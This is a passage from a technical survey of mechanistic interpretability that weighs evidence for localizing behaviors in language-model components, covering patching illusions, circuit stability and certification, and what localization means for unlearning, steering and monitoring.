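Makelov and colleagues used this similarity to approximate ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with a slightly generalized patch along one direction. The two interventions had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001, so the new fact had essentially disappeared. They also proved that every one-direction patch in an MLP block has a matching rank-one edit that makes the same change to the block's output at the patched token.

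An edit can therefore insert a new fact by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the original fact. This would explain why ROME works at so many layers. Using a dormant pathway is acceptable for editing, since the purpose is to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't prove that the block stored the original fact.

### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object to both the word "illusion" and the test for it. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the signal. Yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because adding (0, −1, 2) to the activations leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises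 the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test makes the true direction look like an illusion.

The result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would strengthen their objection. The rescaled patch does raise the output to 5, but the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling. Neither version of the test therefore singles out the true direction. Because this network has only one output, only one direction is connected to it, and both vectors reduce to that direction. GPT-2's MLP blocks have 768 outputs, so two directions can remain distinct under the test.

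Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in just 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they take this to mean that the experiment found nothing. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so removing nearly half of the lead through one of them is a large effect. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues also fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only inserts "Rome" would pass this test without representing anything general about landmarks.

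The two groups disagree less than they appear to. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search, they also found information about the order of the names in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can have a substantial effect in a block that normally contributes little, and Wu and colleagues show that a large disconnected part does not by itself make a direction illusory. Makelov and colleagues also concede that a change of coordinates in the three-neuron network turns the illusory direction into the true one. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that the boundaries of units such as MLP blocks are meaningful.

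### Silencing a brain area

Neuroscientists have a related problem with experiments that switch off a brain area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they temporarily silenced the motor cortex with an injected drug, the rats performed much worse. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, and the researchers then destroyed that part completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat could still press the lever correctly.

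Otchy and colleagues saw the same pattern in zebra finches. Silencing a small area called Nif ruined the birds' songs, but birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed two days later. Nif excites another area, HVC, which is essential for song. Recordings suggested that the sudden loss of Nif disrupted song by reducing activity in HVC, and that song recovered over the following days as HVC activity did. They call an area permissive if other areas need its activity to work, and instructive if it supplies essential information or computation.

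Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the finches to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component affects a behavior without showing what it contributes. They compare the finches' recovery to self-repair in language models, but the comparison is loose. A model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so nothing recovers over days. Self-repair also makes a component look less important, whereas silencing Nif made it look more important. The finch result is closer to Yavuz's finding that the model needed a nearly constant signal for every question about capitals.

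A behavior may have depended on a brain area even if it survives the area's permanent loss. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) silenced the primary visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. Silencing it on a third of trials badly impaired the mice's performance. When the researchers silenced it throughout every session, performance largely recovered by the first full day of continuous silencing. The impairment came back when they returned to occasional silencing. They concluded that the mice normally rely on this area but can switch to others. This is closer to redundancy in a language model than to a permissive role.

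### Controls for a claim about location

To support a claim about location, researchers should also make edits at random places of the same size, training each edit or searching for each direction as hard as they did at the chosen place. A random direction is too weak a comparison for an optimized one.

The random components should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, follow this rule when they study how models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt, and they check their chosen heads on fresh prompts. Ablating six heads they had assigned to one step did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers, so they attribute that step to a population of about twenty heads. One random draw may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random-head ablation with eight more draws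 per model and reports that the results stayed within about one percentage point in OLMo 1B but depended mostly on the draw in Pythia 1B.

A second control replaces activations or inputs with others that have the same relevant content, to check that the effect depends on that content and not on disruption in general. When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with one from the opposite class, such as a complaint in place of a compliment, the relative probability of the two labels typically changed by a factor of about 18. Using a different sentence of the same class and length changed it by only about 8%. Patching experiments can make the same comparison.

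A successful edit shows at most that changing a component is enough to change the behavior, so researchers also need to test whether the component is necessary. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires those heads to be the only place that controls it, or at least a necessary one. Testing necessity means ablating the component. Comparing the effects of setting its activations to zero and replacing them with values from matched prompts, as Yavuz did, helps to avoid mistaking a permissive component for an instructive one. If the behavior persists, the researcher should ablate suspected backup components too.

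## How can a localization be reported with its uncertainty?

Even when a localization passes these controls, researchers usually publish it as a single list of components, without indicating how easily the list could have been different. Geneticists instead publish credible sets, and some newer methods attempt something similar for language models by counting how often each component is selected when the prompts or settings change. Others score whole sets of components at once.

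### How much circuits vary from sample to sample

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. The effect of patching a connection is fixed for any one prompt and its corrupted version. But a researcher who calls a connection important for a task usually means that its average effect over all prompts of that kind is large, and that average has to be estimated from a sample. A selection rule then uses the estimated averages to choose which connections to include in the circuit.

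In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP (edge attribution patching), a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. This variation is tolerable if you only want the average, since a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of just 5% of the mean over 100 prompts. It becomes a problem when connections are selected by a cutoff, because two connections whose averages differ by 2% can fall on opposite sides of it.

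Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much their result varied. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset, and ran the whole search on each. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits (shared connections divided by those found in either circuit) was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections.

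Circuits overlapped by about 0.79 across fresh datasets and about 0.80 across paraphrased prompts, so they were more stable than across resamples of one dataset. The first result is surprising, because two fresh datasets should differ at least as much as two resamples of the same one. The datasets may have differed in size, and the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

Some of the instability also arises because the circuits were small and inaccurate. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the circuits had 3 to 33 connections. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71. On the indirect-object task, these circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar weakness in EAP-IG, one of the methods Méloux and colleagues used. On a copying task in the larger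 Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while a slower search recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. A search that finds more accurate circuits might therefore also be more stable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They add that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since it may come from small samples or approximation errors. Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique either. For example, if heads A and B feed an OR gate, a search program that always tests A first will always discard it and report a perfectly stable circuit containing only B.

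### Counting across settings

*CIRCUS* varies the settings instead of the prompts. The method starts from an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly features that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations, and each connection between them has a weight. Researchers prune such graphs with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for connections. *CIRCUS* prunes the same graph with B different pairs of thresholds and gives each connection e the score

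s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Connections with a score of 1 form the core. Those from 0.5 up to 1 are "contingent", and those below 0.5 count as noise.

If each pair of thresholds is stricter than the last, the core is identical to the strictest graph and the counting adds no information. The method therefore pairs strict thresholds with loose ones, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many connections and another does the opposite.

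In Gemma 2 2B, with nine settings and 50 short factual prompts, pairs of pruned graphs had an average overlap of 0.33. The core was about 40 times smaller than all the graphs combined. A patching test on 20 prompts copied the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, 1.6 for nodes matched on influence, and 34.2 for every node that appeared in any of the graphs. The core therefore matters, but much of the effect depends on nodes outside it.

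The scores also depend on which settings the researcher includes. With nine settings, the core carried more of the graph's total weight than an equal number of random connections on 37 of the 50 prompts. With five settings, it did so on only 20. In a smaller analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between a connection's score and the effect of ablating it was 0.29, so surviving many thresholds is weak evidence of causal importance.

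Redundancy is also a problem for this kind of counting. If half the settings keep component A and the other half keep component B, each scores 0.5 and neither enters the core, even though the model needs one of them. Three interchangeable heads would score about 0.33 each, and the method would discard all three as noise.

The Pythia experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. The connections found in all five conditions were not enough for the copying task, but those found in at least three were almost enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar result for subject–verb agreement, where the connections shared by most conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy in all five models. It is therefore safer to keep the connections found in most runs than to keep only those found in every run.

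### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a guarantee about how a circuit responds to changes in the dataset. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p_del, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component or connection makes it into the circuit.
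3. Certify it as "in" if that share is reliably above a threshold τ, or as "out" if the share of runs that exclude it is. Otherwise, abstain.

According to their theorem, the certified decisions hold, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del), rounded down

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces r examples. Step 1 deletes all of them with probability p_del^r, and the search then runs on the same data as it would have without the replacement. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − p_del^r. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ.

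The main image experiments used a deletion probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95. The formula then gives a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. To cover five changes at the same threshold, each run would have to delete about 89% of the examples, which would work only with a large dataset. The largest radius Anani and colleagues report is 59.

The argument also supports slightly less than the theorem's wording suggests. It guarantees that a component's share stays above one half, but not that it stays above 0.95. In the worst case, replacing one image could lower the share from 0.951 to 0.551, and the procedure would then abstain on the component, though it could not certify it as "out".

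The guarantee also doesn't extend to a different search method, ablation or metric, or establish that a certified component causes the behavior. For the OR gate above, the procedure would certify B as "in" and A as "out", with high confidence in both decisions, although either head alone is enough to produce the behavior.

Leaving out the unstable components makes circuits smaller. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect-object task reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary EAP-IG circuit. For the task of completing a year with a larger number, it needed 1% instead of 4%. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion rate and threshold for each task and reported the best configuration, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere.

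The image results look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the intact network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. However, each circuit is for a single class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%.

### Are there Bayesian or conformal methods?

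No published method appears to give calibrated probabilities for which components are responsible for a behavior. Existing approaches to uncertainty in language models include Bayesian methods and conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. But Krasnovsky's *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025) classes both as black-box methods, which quantify uncertainty about a model's output. It proposes a complementary signal computed from a circuit inside the model, but this signal doesn't give a probability that the circuit is the right one either.

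A conformal set of components would require similar cases in which researchers already know the responsible component. Such cases exist mainly for small models that researchers built around a known circuit. A Bayesian method would have to specify how probable the experimental results are under each hypothesis about the circuit. *CIRCUS* compares its scores to posterior inclusion probabilities but notes that they are only frequencies over the chosen settings. Méloux and colleagues suggest that their resampled circuits could serve as a first approximation to a posterior distribution over circuits, and leave developing a proper one to future work.

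Researchers in other fields have also been unsure whether resampling frequencies can substitute for such probabilities. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) tested the frequencies on simulated data with known causes. They were a reliable guide to confidence in some simulations but far from reliable in another, although a larger sample might have helped there.

### A worked example

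Suppose a researcher scores attention heads with probes and repeats the analysis on 1,000 resamplings of the prompts. Head A ranks first 520 times, B 390 times, C 70 times and D 20 times. Starting with the head that ranks first most often, the researcher adds heads to a set until they account for at least 95% of the resamplings. A and B account for 91%, and adding C brings the total to 98%, so the researcher reports the set A, B and C.

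This looks like a credible set, but the 52% measures how often A's average score comes out highest when the prompts are resampled, not the probability that A is responsible. If the probes detect information that the model never uses, the same error affects every resample. The frequencies also add up to 100% only because exactly one head ranks first each time, which would be true even if A and B were both responsible, or if neither were.

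Among the resamples in which A or B came first, A won 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 standard errors. With 100 times as many prompts and the same average scores, the lead would grow to 1.8 standard errors and A would beat B about 96% of the time. The 95% set would then probably shrink to A alone, even if B did exactly the same job.

The set is more useful as a shortlist for interventions. Three heads form only seven groups, so the researcher can afford to ablate every one of them. For A and B, clean results would read as follows:

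| Behavior lost without A | Without B | Without both | Likely structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | A alone is responsible |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | Redundant pair |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Chain or AND gate |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Each head supplies half |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Neither is needed, or a third component can replace both |

A researcher can distinguish a chain from an AND gate by restoring only B's clean activation in a corrupted run. This recovers the whole behavior if A feeds B, and none of it if the behavior requires both heads independently.

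In a messier, more realistic case, ablating A might remove 30% of the behavior, ablating B 25%, and ablating both 90%. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 35 points, which suggests partial redundancy. The researcher can again resample the prompts, repeat the calculation on each resample, and report an interval for the 35 points. That interval describes a defined quantity, the extra loss from removing both heads together, and it narrows as the number of prompts grows.

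### Two kinds of candidate set

"A or B" can mean two things. In a genetic credible set, it means that at least one of the variants is probably causal, but nobody knows which. In a set of interchangeable components, it means that any one of them is enough to produce the behavior, and the researcher may be nearly certain of this.

More data shrinks only the first kind of set. If A and B are redundant, a larger experiment confirms that either is enough. A procedure that keeps narrowing the list, as the ranking in the example does, would then wrongly drop one of them.

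Ignorance and redundancy can also occur together. A researcher might establish that two of five heads are interchangeable without yet knowing which two. SuSiE reports a separate credible set for each genetic signal, and a report on a language model could likewise list separate groups of components. It would also need to specify whether components are grouped because the researcher can't tell which one matters or because any one of them is enough. A single inclusion frequency can't make this distinction, since a score of 0.5 could belong to a borderline connection that barely matters or to one of two connections that are each sufficient alone.

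### Methods that score whole sets

Testing every group of components is impossible in a full-sized model, so some methods search for a good set directly. Yan and colleagues look for the set of at most S components whose joint replacement has the largest effect. They attach a dial m, between 0 and 1, to each component:

activation = (1 − m) × normal value + m × value from the other prompt

Gradient descent adjusts all the dials at once. A penalty that grows over time pushes each dial toward 0 or 1 until only S components remain on.

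They tested the method on gender bias, using prompts that differ in a pronoun. The table gives the effect of the chosen sets on one dataset, WinoBias, when each method could select 10% of a model's attention heads.

| Model | Best of 1,000 random sets | Heads with the largest single effects | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.190 | 0.374 | 0.381 |
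| GPT-2 large | 0.164 | 0.353 | 0.356 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.221 | 0.523 | 0.546 |

The joint search easily beat the random sets in the larger models. Its advantage over taking the strongest single heads was small but grew when the methods could select more heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, on another dataset, taking the strongest single heads did better at 10% (0.450 against 0.366).

In GPT-2 small, the best random set of heads achieved 73% of the joint search's effect, so the heads the search chose are far from the only ones that matter. Picking the strongest single heads also gave a different set with almost the same effect. When each method selected 20% of the heads, about 29, the two sets shared about 18 (an overlap of 0.44), and their effects were 0.111 and 0.115. The joint search returns one set and doesn't indicate that another would have worked nearly as well.

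The joint search had a much larger advantage for MLP neurons, where its effects eventually exceeded those of the strongest single neurons by many orders of magnitude. These numbers call for caution because the measure is a ratio of two probabilities. A search can maximize it by driving the denominator toward zero, which may mean that the search has broken the model rather than found the source of the bias.

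Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, guard against this by requiring a set to pass two tests. Their prompts contain long runs of the letters B and C, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and ask for one of two arbitrary words. Neither word is correct. What they try to localize is Δ, the change in the model's preference between the words when the letter counts change. They score a set of heads by

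removal = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change produced by patching| / |Δ|

Patching replaces the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite letter count, and the recovery score averages both directions. The search adds one head at a time, tests the whole set together each time, and maximizes the mean of the removal and recovery scores.

Combining the tests helps with exactly the structures that mislead single tests. For idealized gates whose inputs are 1 in one condition and 0 in the other, the scores would be:

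| Structure | Removal, A alone | Recovery, A alone | Combined score, A alone | Combined score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Chain from A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The search would add the second head for either gate. For a chain, it would stop after one head, because one link already passes both tests. Readers can't tell from the finished set which structure produced it, so a report should also include the scores of the individual heads.

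In Pythia-410M, the selected sets did far better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer:

| Order of the letters | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% | 6.9% |

As a harder comparison, Li and colleagues also repeated the entire search for the shuffled prompts 99 times with the condition labels mixed up. The result with the real labels beat all 99 reruns (p = 0.01, the lowest value 99 reruns allow).

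They also tested whether heads found using letter prompts matter for ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Baseline accuracy was 77.2%. Ablating eight heads selected using only letter prompts with yes/no answers lowered it by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of heads matched by layer and 15.2 points for heads selected on the reports themselves.

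The difference from the random sets is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, but Li and colleagues say their tests can't show whether these heads weigh the evidence or only help to write "yes" or "no". When they kept a set fixed and changed the answer words, only 6% of 1,024 conditions still met their standards for both removal and recovery. They also caution that a compact set may not be unique or the smallest possible.

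### Would it help to state the assumptions?

Two position papers from 2026 ask for better reporting of causal claims rather than another algorithm. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow a norm from economics and ask authors to state whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. Authors should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible counterexample for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one.

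Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has such a section. A smaller audit searched the main texts of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part.

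Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. In the worked example, the quantity could be the average loss of behavior after ablation, and the interventions could be ablations of any group of heads drawn from A, B and C. A chain and an AND gate would then belong to the same equivalence class, since both lose the whole behavior whichever head is ablated. A redundant pair would not, because it predicts different results. The researcher can then report the equivalence class as the remaining uncertainty, and report redundancy as a finding if the ablations reveal it.

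Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supports. The count depends on how they interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. Their most relevant example is patching. They say it can show that a set of components is sufficient to change a behavior, but not that the set is necessary or unique. They argue that necessity requires a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on the same prompt without the set, and that such claims are mostly impossible to verify.

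This seems too pessimistic about necessity. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the set ablated, and Méloux and colleagues point out that the effect of a specific intervention on a specific input can be computed exactly. That effect still depends on what replaces the missing activation. Uniqueness is much harder to establish because it is a claim about every other set, and nobody can test them all.

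Disclosure would probably have prevented only some of the mistakes described so far. If Meng and colleagues had listed "editing works best where tracing is strongest" as an assumption, someone might have tested it fact by fact sooner. But they did publish their conjecture that any middle layer would work, and many later summaries left it out. Two of Mahale's hypothetical analysts could each disclose every choice and still place the same behavior at opposite ends of the network. Disclosure also wouldn't reveal a dormant pathway unless someone had looked for it.

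Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to tell serious assumptions from perfunctory ones. But their rules still let an author address an assumption without any experiment, by stating what finding would count against it instead of running a test or a sensitivity analysis.

A stricter rule would require at least one experiment that could have favored a different location. For heads A and B, researchers could report how much of the behavior the model loses without A, without B, and without both, with uncertainty intervals. They could compare these losses with those for equally well-optimized pairs from the same layers, and list the heads they never tested together. Readers could then judge whether "A or B" means that either head is enough or that the researchers don't know which one matters.

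## What does this mean for targeted safety interventions?

Safety researchers could use a localization to remove dangerous knowledge or a harmful tendency from a model, steer the model away from it, or monitor certain components for signs of it. A list of components that works for one of these uses can fail for another.

Suppose a model can produce a harmful behavior through attention heads A and B together, B and C together, or D alone. To remove the behavior, engineers have to disable at least one head in each of these three sets. Disabling B and D is enough. If they disable A, B and C instead, they change more of the model but the behavior remains, because D can still produce it.

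Steering requires only one place where a change is strong enough to determine the output. That place may be outside all three sets, just as edits to randomly chosen heads could make a model more truthful. Monitoring is more like removal, because the monitor has to read at least one member of every set. A monitor that reads only A and B would miss whatever the model does through D.

### Removing knowledge for good

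Unlearning is the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Most methods adjust the weights to make the model worse on a "forget set" of examples while preserving its performance on a "retain set". The simplest test is to ask the model about the removed facts. A stricter test is to retrain the model on some of those facts and then ask about the others. If it answers correctly, the unlearning had only hidden those other facts.

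Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used this test to compare ways of choosing where to edit. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport each model associated with 16 or 64 athletes, training about the same number of weights under each localization method. The methods included causal tracing and what they call fact lookup, which chose the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying an athlete's sport rose sharply.

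Retraining the edited models on half of the athletes recovered up to 63% of the original facts about the other half when causal tracing had chosen where to edit, but only about 20% when fact lookup had. Guo and colleagues argue that methods based on the output tend to select components that extract an answer and format it, so editing them leaves intact the earlier layers that supply the answer. As evidence, they used probes after edits guided by causal tracing and could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers.

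The relearning result comes from one task with three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. On the other tasks, the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever location the researchers had edited. Still, the study showed that two localizations can look similar immediately after an edit and differ later.

### When the true location is known

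Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided the problem of finding the right location by choosing it themselves. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors:

1. Train the model on 90% of the questions, letting all its weights change.
2. Train it on the other 10%, but let only a random tenth of the MLP neurons' output weights change. The new facts can then be stored only there.
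3. Unlearn those facts by changing either the same tenth or a different random tenth.

They repeated this five times for each of four unlearning methods. The table shows how well each edit balanced forgetting and retention, where higher scores are better.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B, true location | Llama 3.1 8B, other location | OLMo 2 7B, true location | OLMo 2 7B, other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
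| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Editing the true location made no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. In a separate experiment, three existing localization methods all did slightly worse than choosing neurons at random. Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed.

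However, their main experiments measured how well the model could reproduce the facts right after unlearning, not whether the facts returned after further training. An edit in the wrong place could pass this test by overriding the stored facts, much as ROME can insert a new fact at almost any layer.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, added the missing test. They trained invented people's personal details into preselected weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The details to forget and the details to keep went into different weights. They then compared three existing unlearning methods with one that could change only the weights holding the details to forget. These are the results for email addresses in the larger model:

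| Method | Share of a removed address the model still got right | Change in general knowledge (MMLU) | Match with the true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | +0.2 points | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | −1.5 points | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | −28.8 points | 0.512 |
| Restricted to the true location | 1.6% | −1.5 points | 0.911 |

The last column compares weights using a measure of how the method changed them. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true location scores higher than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the first two measures, MemFlex exactly matched the edit at the true location, but it also made the model assign almost no probability to answers it was supposed to preserve.

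The methods' results diverged after the researchers trained the models on other people's details. Many of the removed email addresses resurfaced in the models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, while the models edited at the true location leaked the fewest. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO prevented leaks equally well, and in one setting MemFlex leaked nothing.

This is encouraging evidence that editing the right location makes removal last longer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the restricted edit also used a different training objective from the other three methods. Boglioni and colleagues did not apply that objective to an equal number of weights elsewhere. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison but did not train the edited models further. An experiment that made the comparison and then trained the edited models further would be more convincing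 than either study.

Both studies also planted their facts late in training, in a small part of the model. Knowledge from ordinary training may be more scattered. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that two methods, NPO and SimNPO, kept their effects contained when fine-tuning had added the target knowledge, but not when the model had learned it throughout its original training. Localization can still help in such cases. *KUDA* (2026) reports that unlearning worked much better at layers where MLP blocks had large causal effects than at layers where attention had them, though it did not work well in the first few layers.

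### Missing one place is enough to fail

Unlearning methods often edit only MLP blocks, because earlier research linked these blocks to factual recall. But a model also holds some knowledge in its token embeddings. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested whether this overlooked knowledge helps a model relearn removed concepts. They removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from two models and asked four-option multiple-choice questions.

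RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the forget set toward a random vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy to 22.8%, about what guessing would give. But after further training on a few paragraphs about the concept, accuracy with earlier methods rose to between 70% and 76%. It rose to only 35% when Suslik and colleagues had edited both the MLP blocks and the embeddings.

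The content of the embedding edit mattered too. Editing only the embeddings lowered accuracy to 45.8% before any retraining, while replacing the same embeddings with an average embedding left it at 69.6% and adding noise left it at 76.9%. Suslik and colleagues edited the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept, so leaving a small part of a model unedited can undo much of the effect of edits elsewhere.

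An edit can also reach the right layers but change the wrong directions within them. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mostly changes the directions along which activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes. On questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the unlearning method RMU lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining on related material brought it back to 54.6%. Their best combination of methods included a new technique that concentrates on the less prominent directions. This combination lowered accuracy to 25.9%, and retraining raised it to only 31.6%. Without the new technique, the same combination reached 37.2% after retraining, so the other methods also contributed to the improvement over RMU. Adding the technique to RMU alone barely helped.

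Resistance to relearning means little if the edit has damaged the whole model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) removed concepts from Gemma 2 2B by editing specific directions in its MLP weights. After retraining, the model regained 51.5% of its original accuracy on the concept. With MEMIT, another editing method, it regained 52.1%, but MEMIT had also cut the model's general knowledge to 57% of its original level and its knowledge of related topics to 38%. The more precise edit kept these at 97% and 84%.

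Removing harmful knowledge may unavoidably damage some harmless knowledge if a model uses the same components or directions for both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. Models that represented the two kinds of knowledge more separately achieved a better balance between forgetting and retention with all three methods tested.

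### Deciding the location during training

Engineers can avoid searching for where a model stores dangerous knowledge by choosing the location in advance. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Articles labeled as biology could change only these parts. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

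They then measured how much further training the model needed to regain the biology knowledge of an ordinary model. The fairest comparison is with a model that never saw the material, because any model can learn biology from new text.

| How the researchers limited biology knowledge | Training steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
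| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Reserving parts of the model, then zeroing them | 350 |

The reserved parts also absorbed much of the unlabeled material. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, where the aim was to remove knowledge of Spanish, up to 40% of the Spanish text went unlabeled. The rest of the model learned no more from this unlabeled text than an ordinary model would learn from 2% of it. Missed labels therefore do less harm than they do with filtering, where the model learns from every missed document as usual.

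The method requires about 5% to 6% more computing power and can't be used on a model that is already trained. Shilov and colleagues tested it only on small models, and measured how well the models predicted biology text rather than whether they could do anything dangerous. The researchers expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Even so, it is the clearest case of a known location making removal more durable, because the researchers chose where the knowledge would be stored instead of inferring where it was.

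### Steering needs one place, but a selective one

Steering requires much less precise localization. If changing one layer reliably stops a behavior, it matters little that changing other layers could have worked too, or that the behavior begins elsewhere. Engineers can also leave the intervention on and adjust its strength.

They do need to know when the intervention does harm. Suppose it prevents 90% of harmful answers and spoils 5% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 100 would lead to a harmful answer, then in 10,000 requests the intervention prevents 90 harmful answers and spoils 495 harmless ones. Testing it only on requests that lead to harmful answers would miss the spoiled ones. Similarly, steering away from wrongly written minus signs also broke nearly all the correct ones.

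Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are mostly not specific to one task, so a safety intervention on them is likely to affect other abilities. Smaller units, such as neurons and directions, can be more selective, but engineers need to check that they also work on examples that weren't used to find them.

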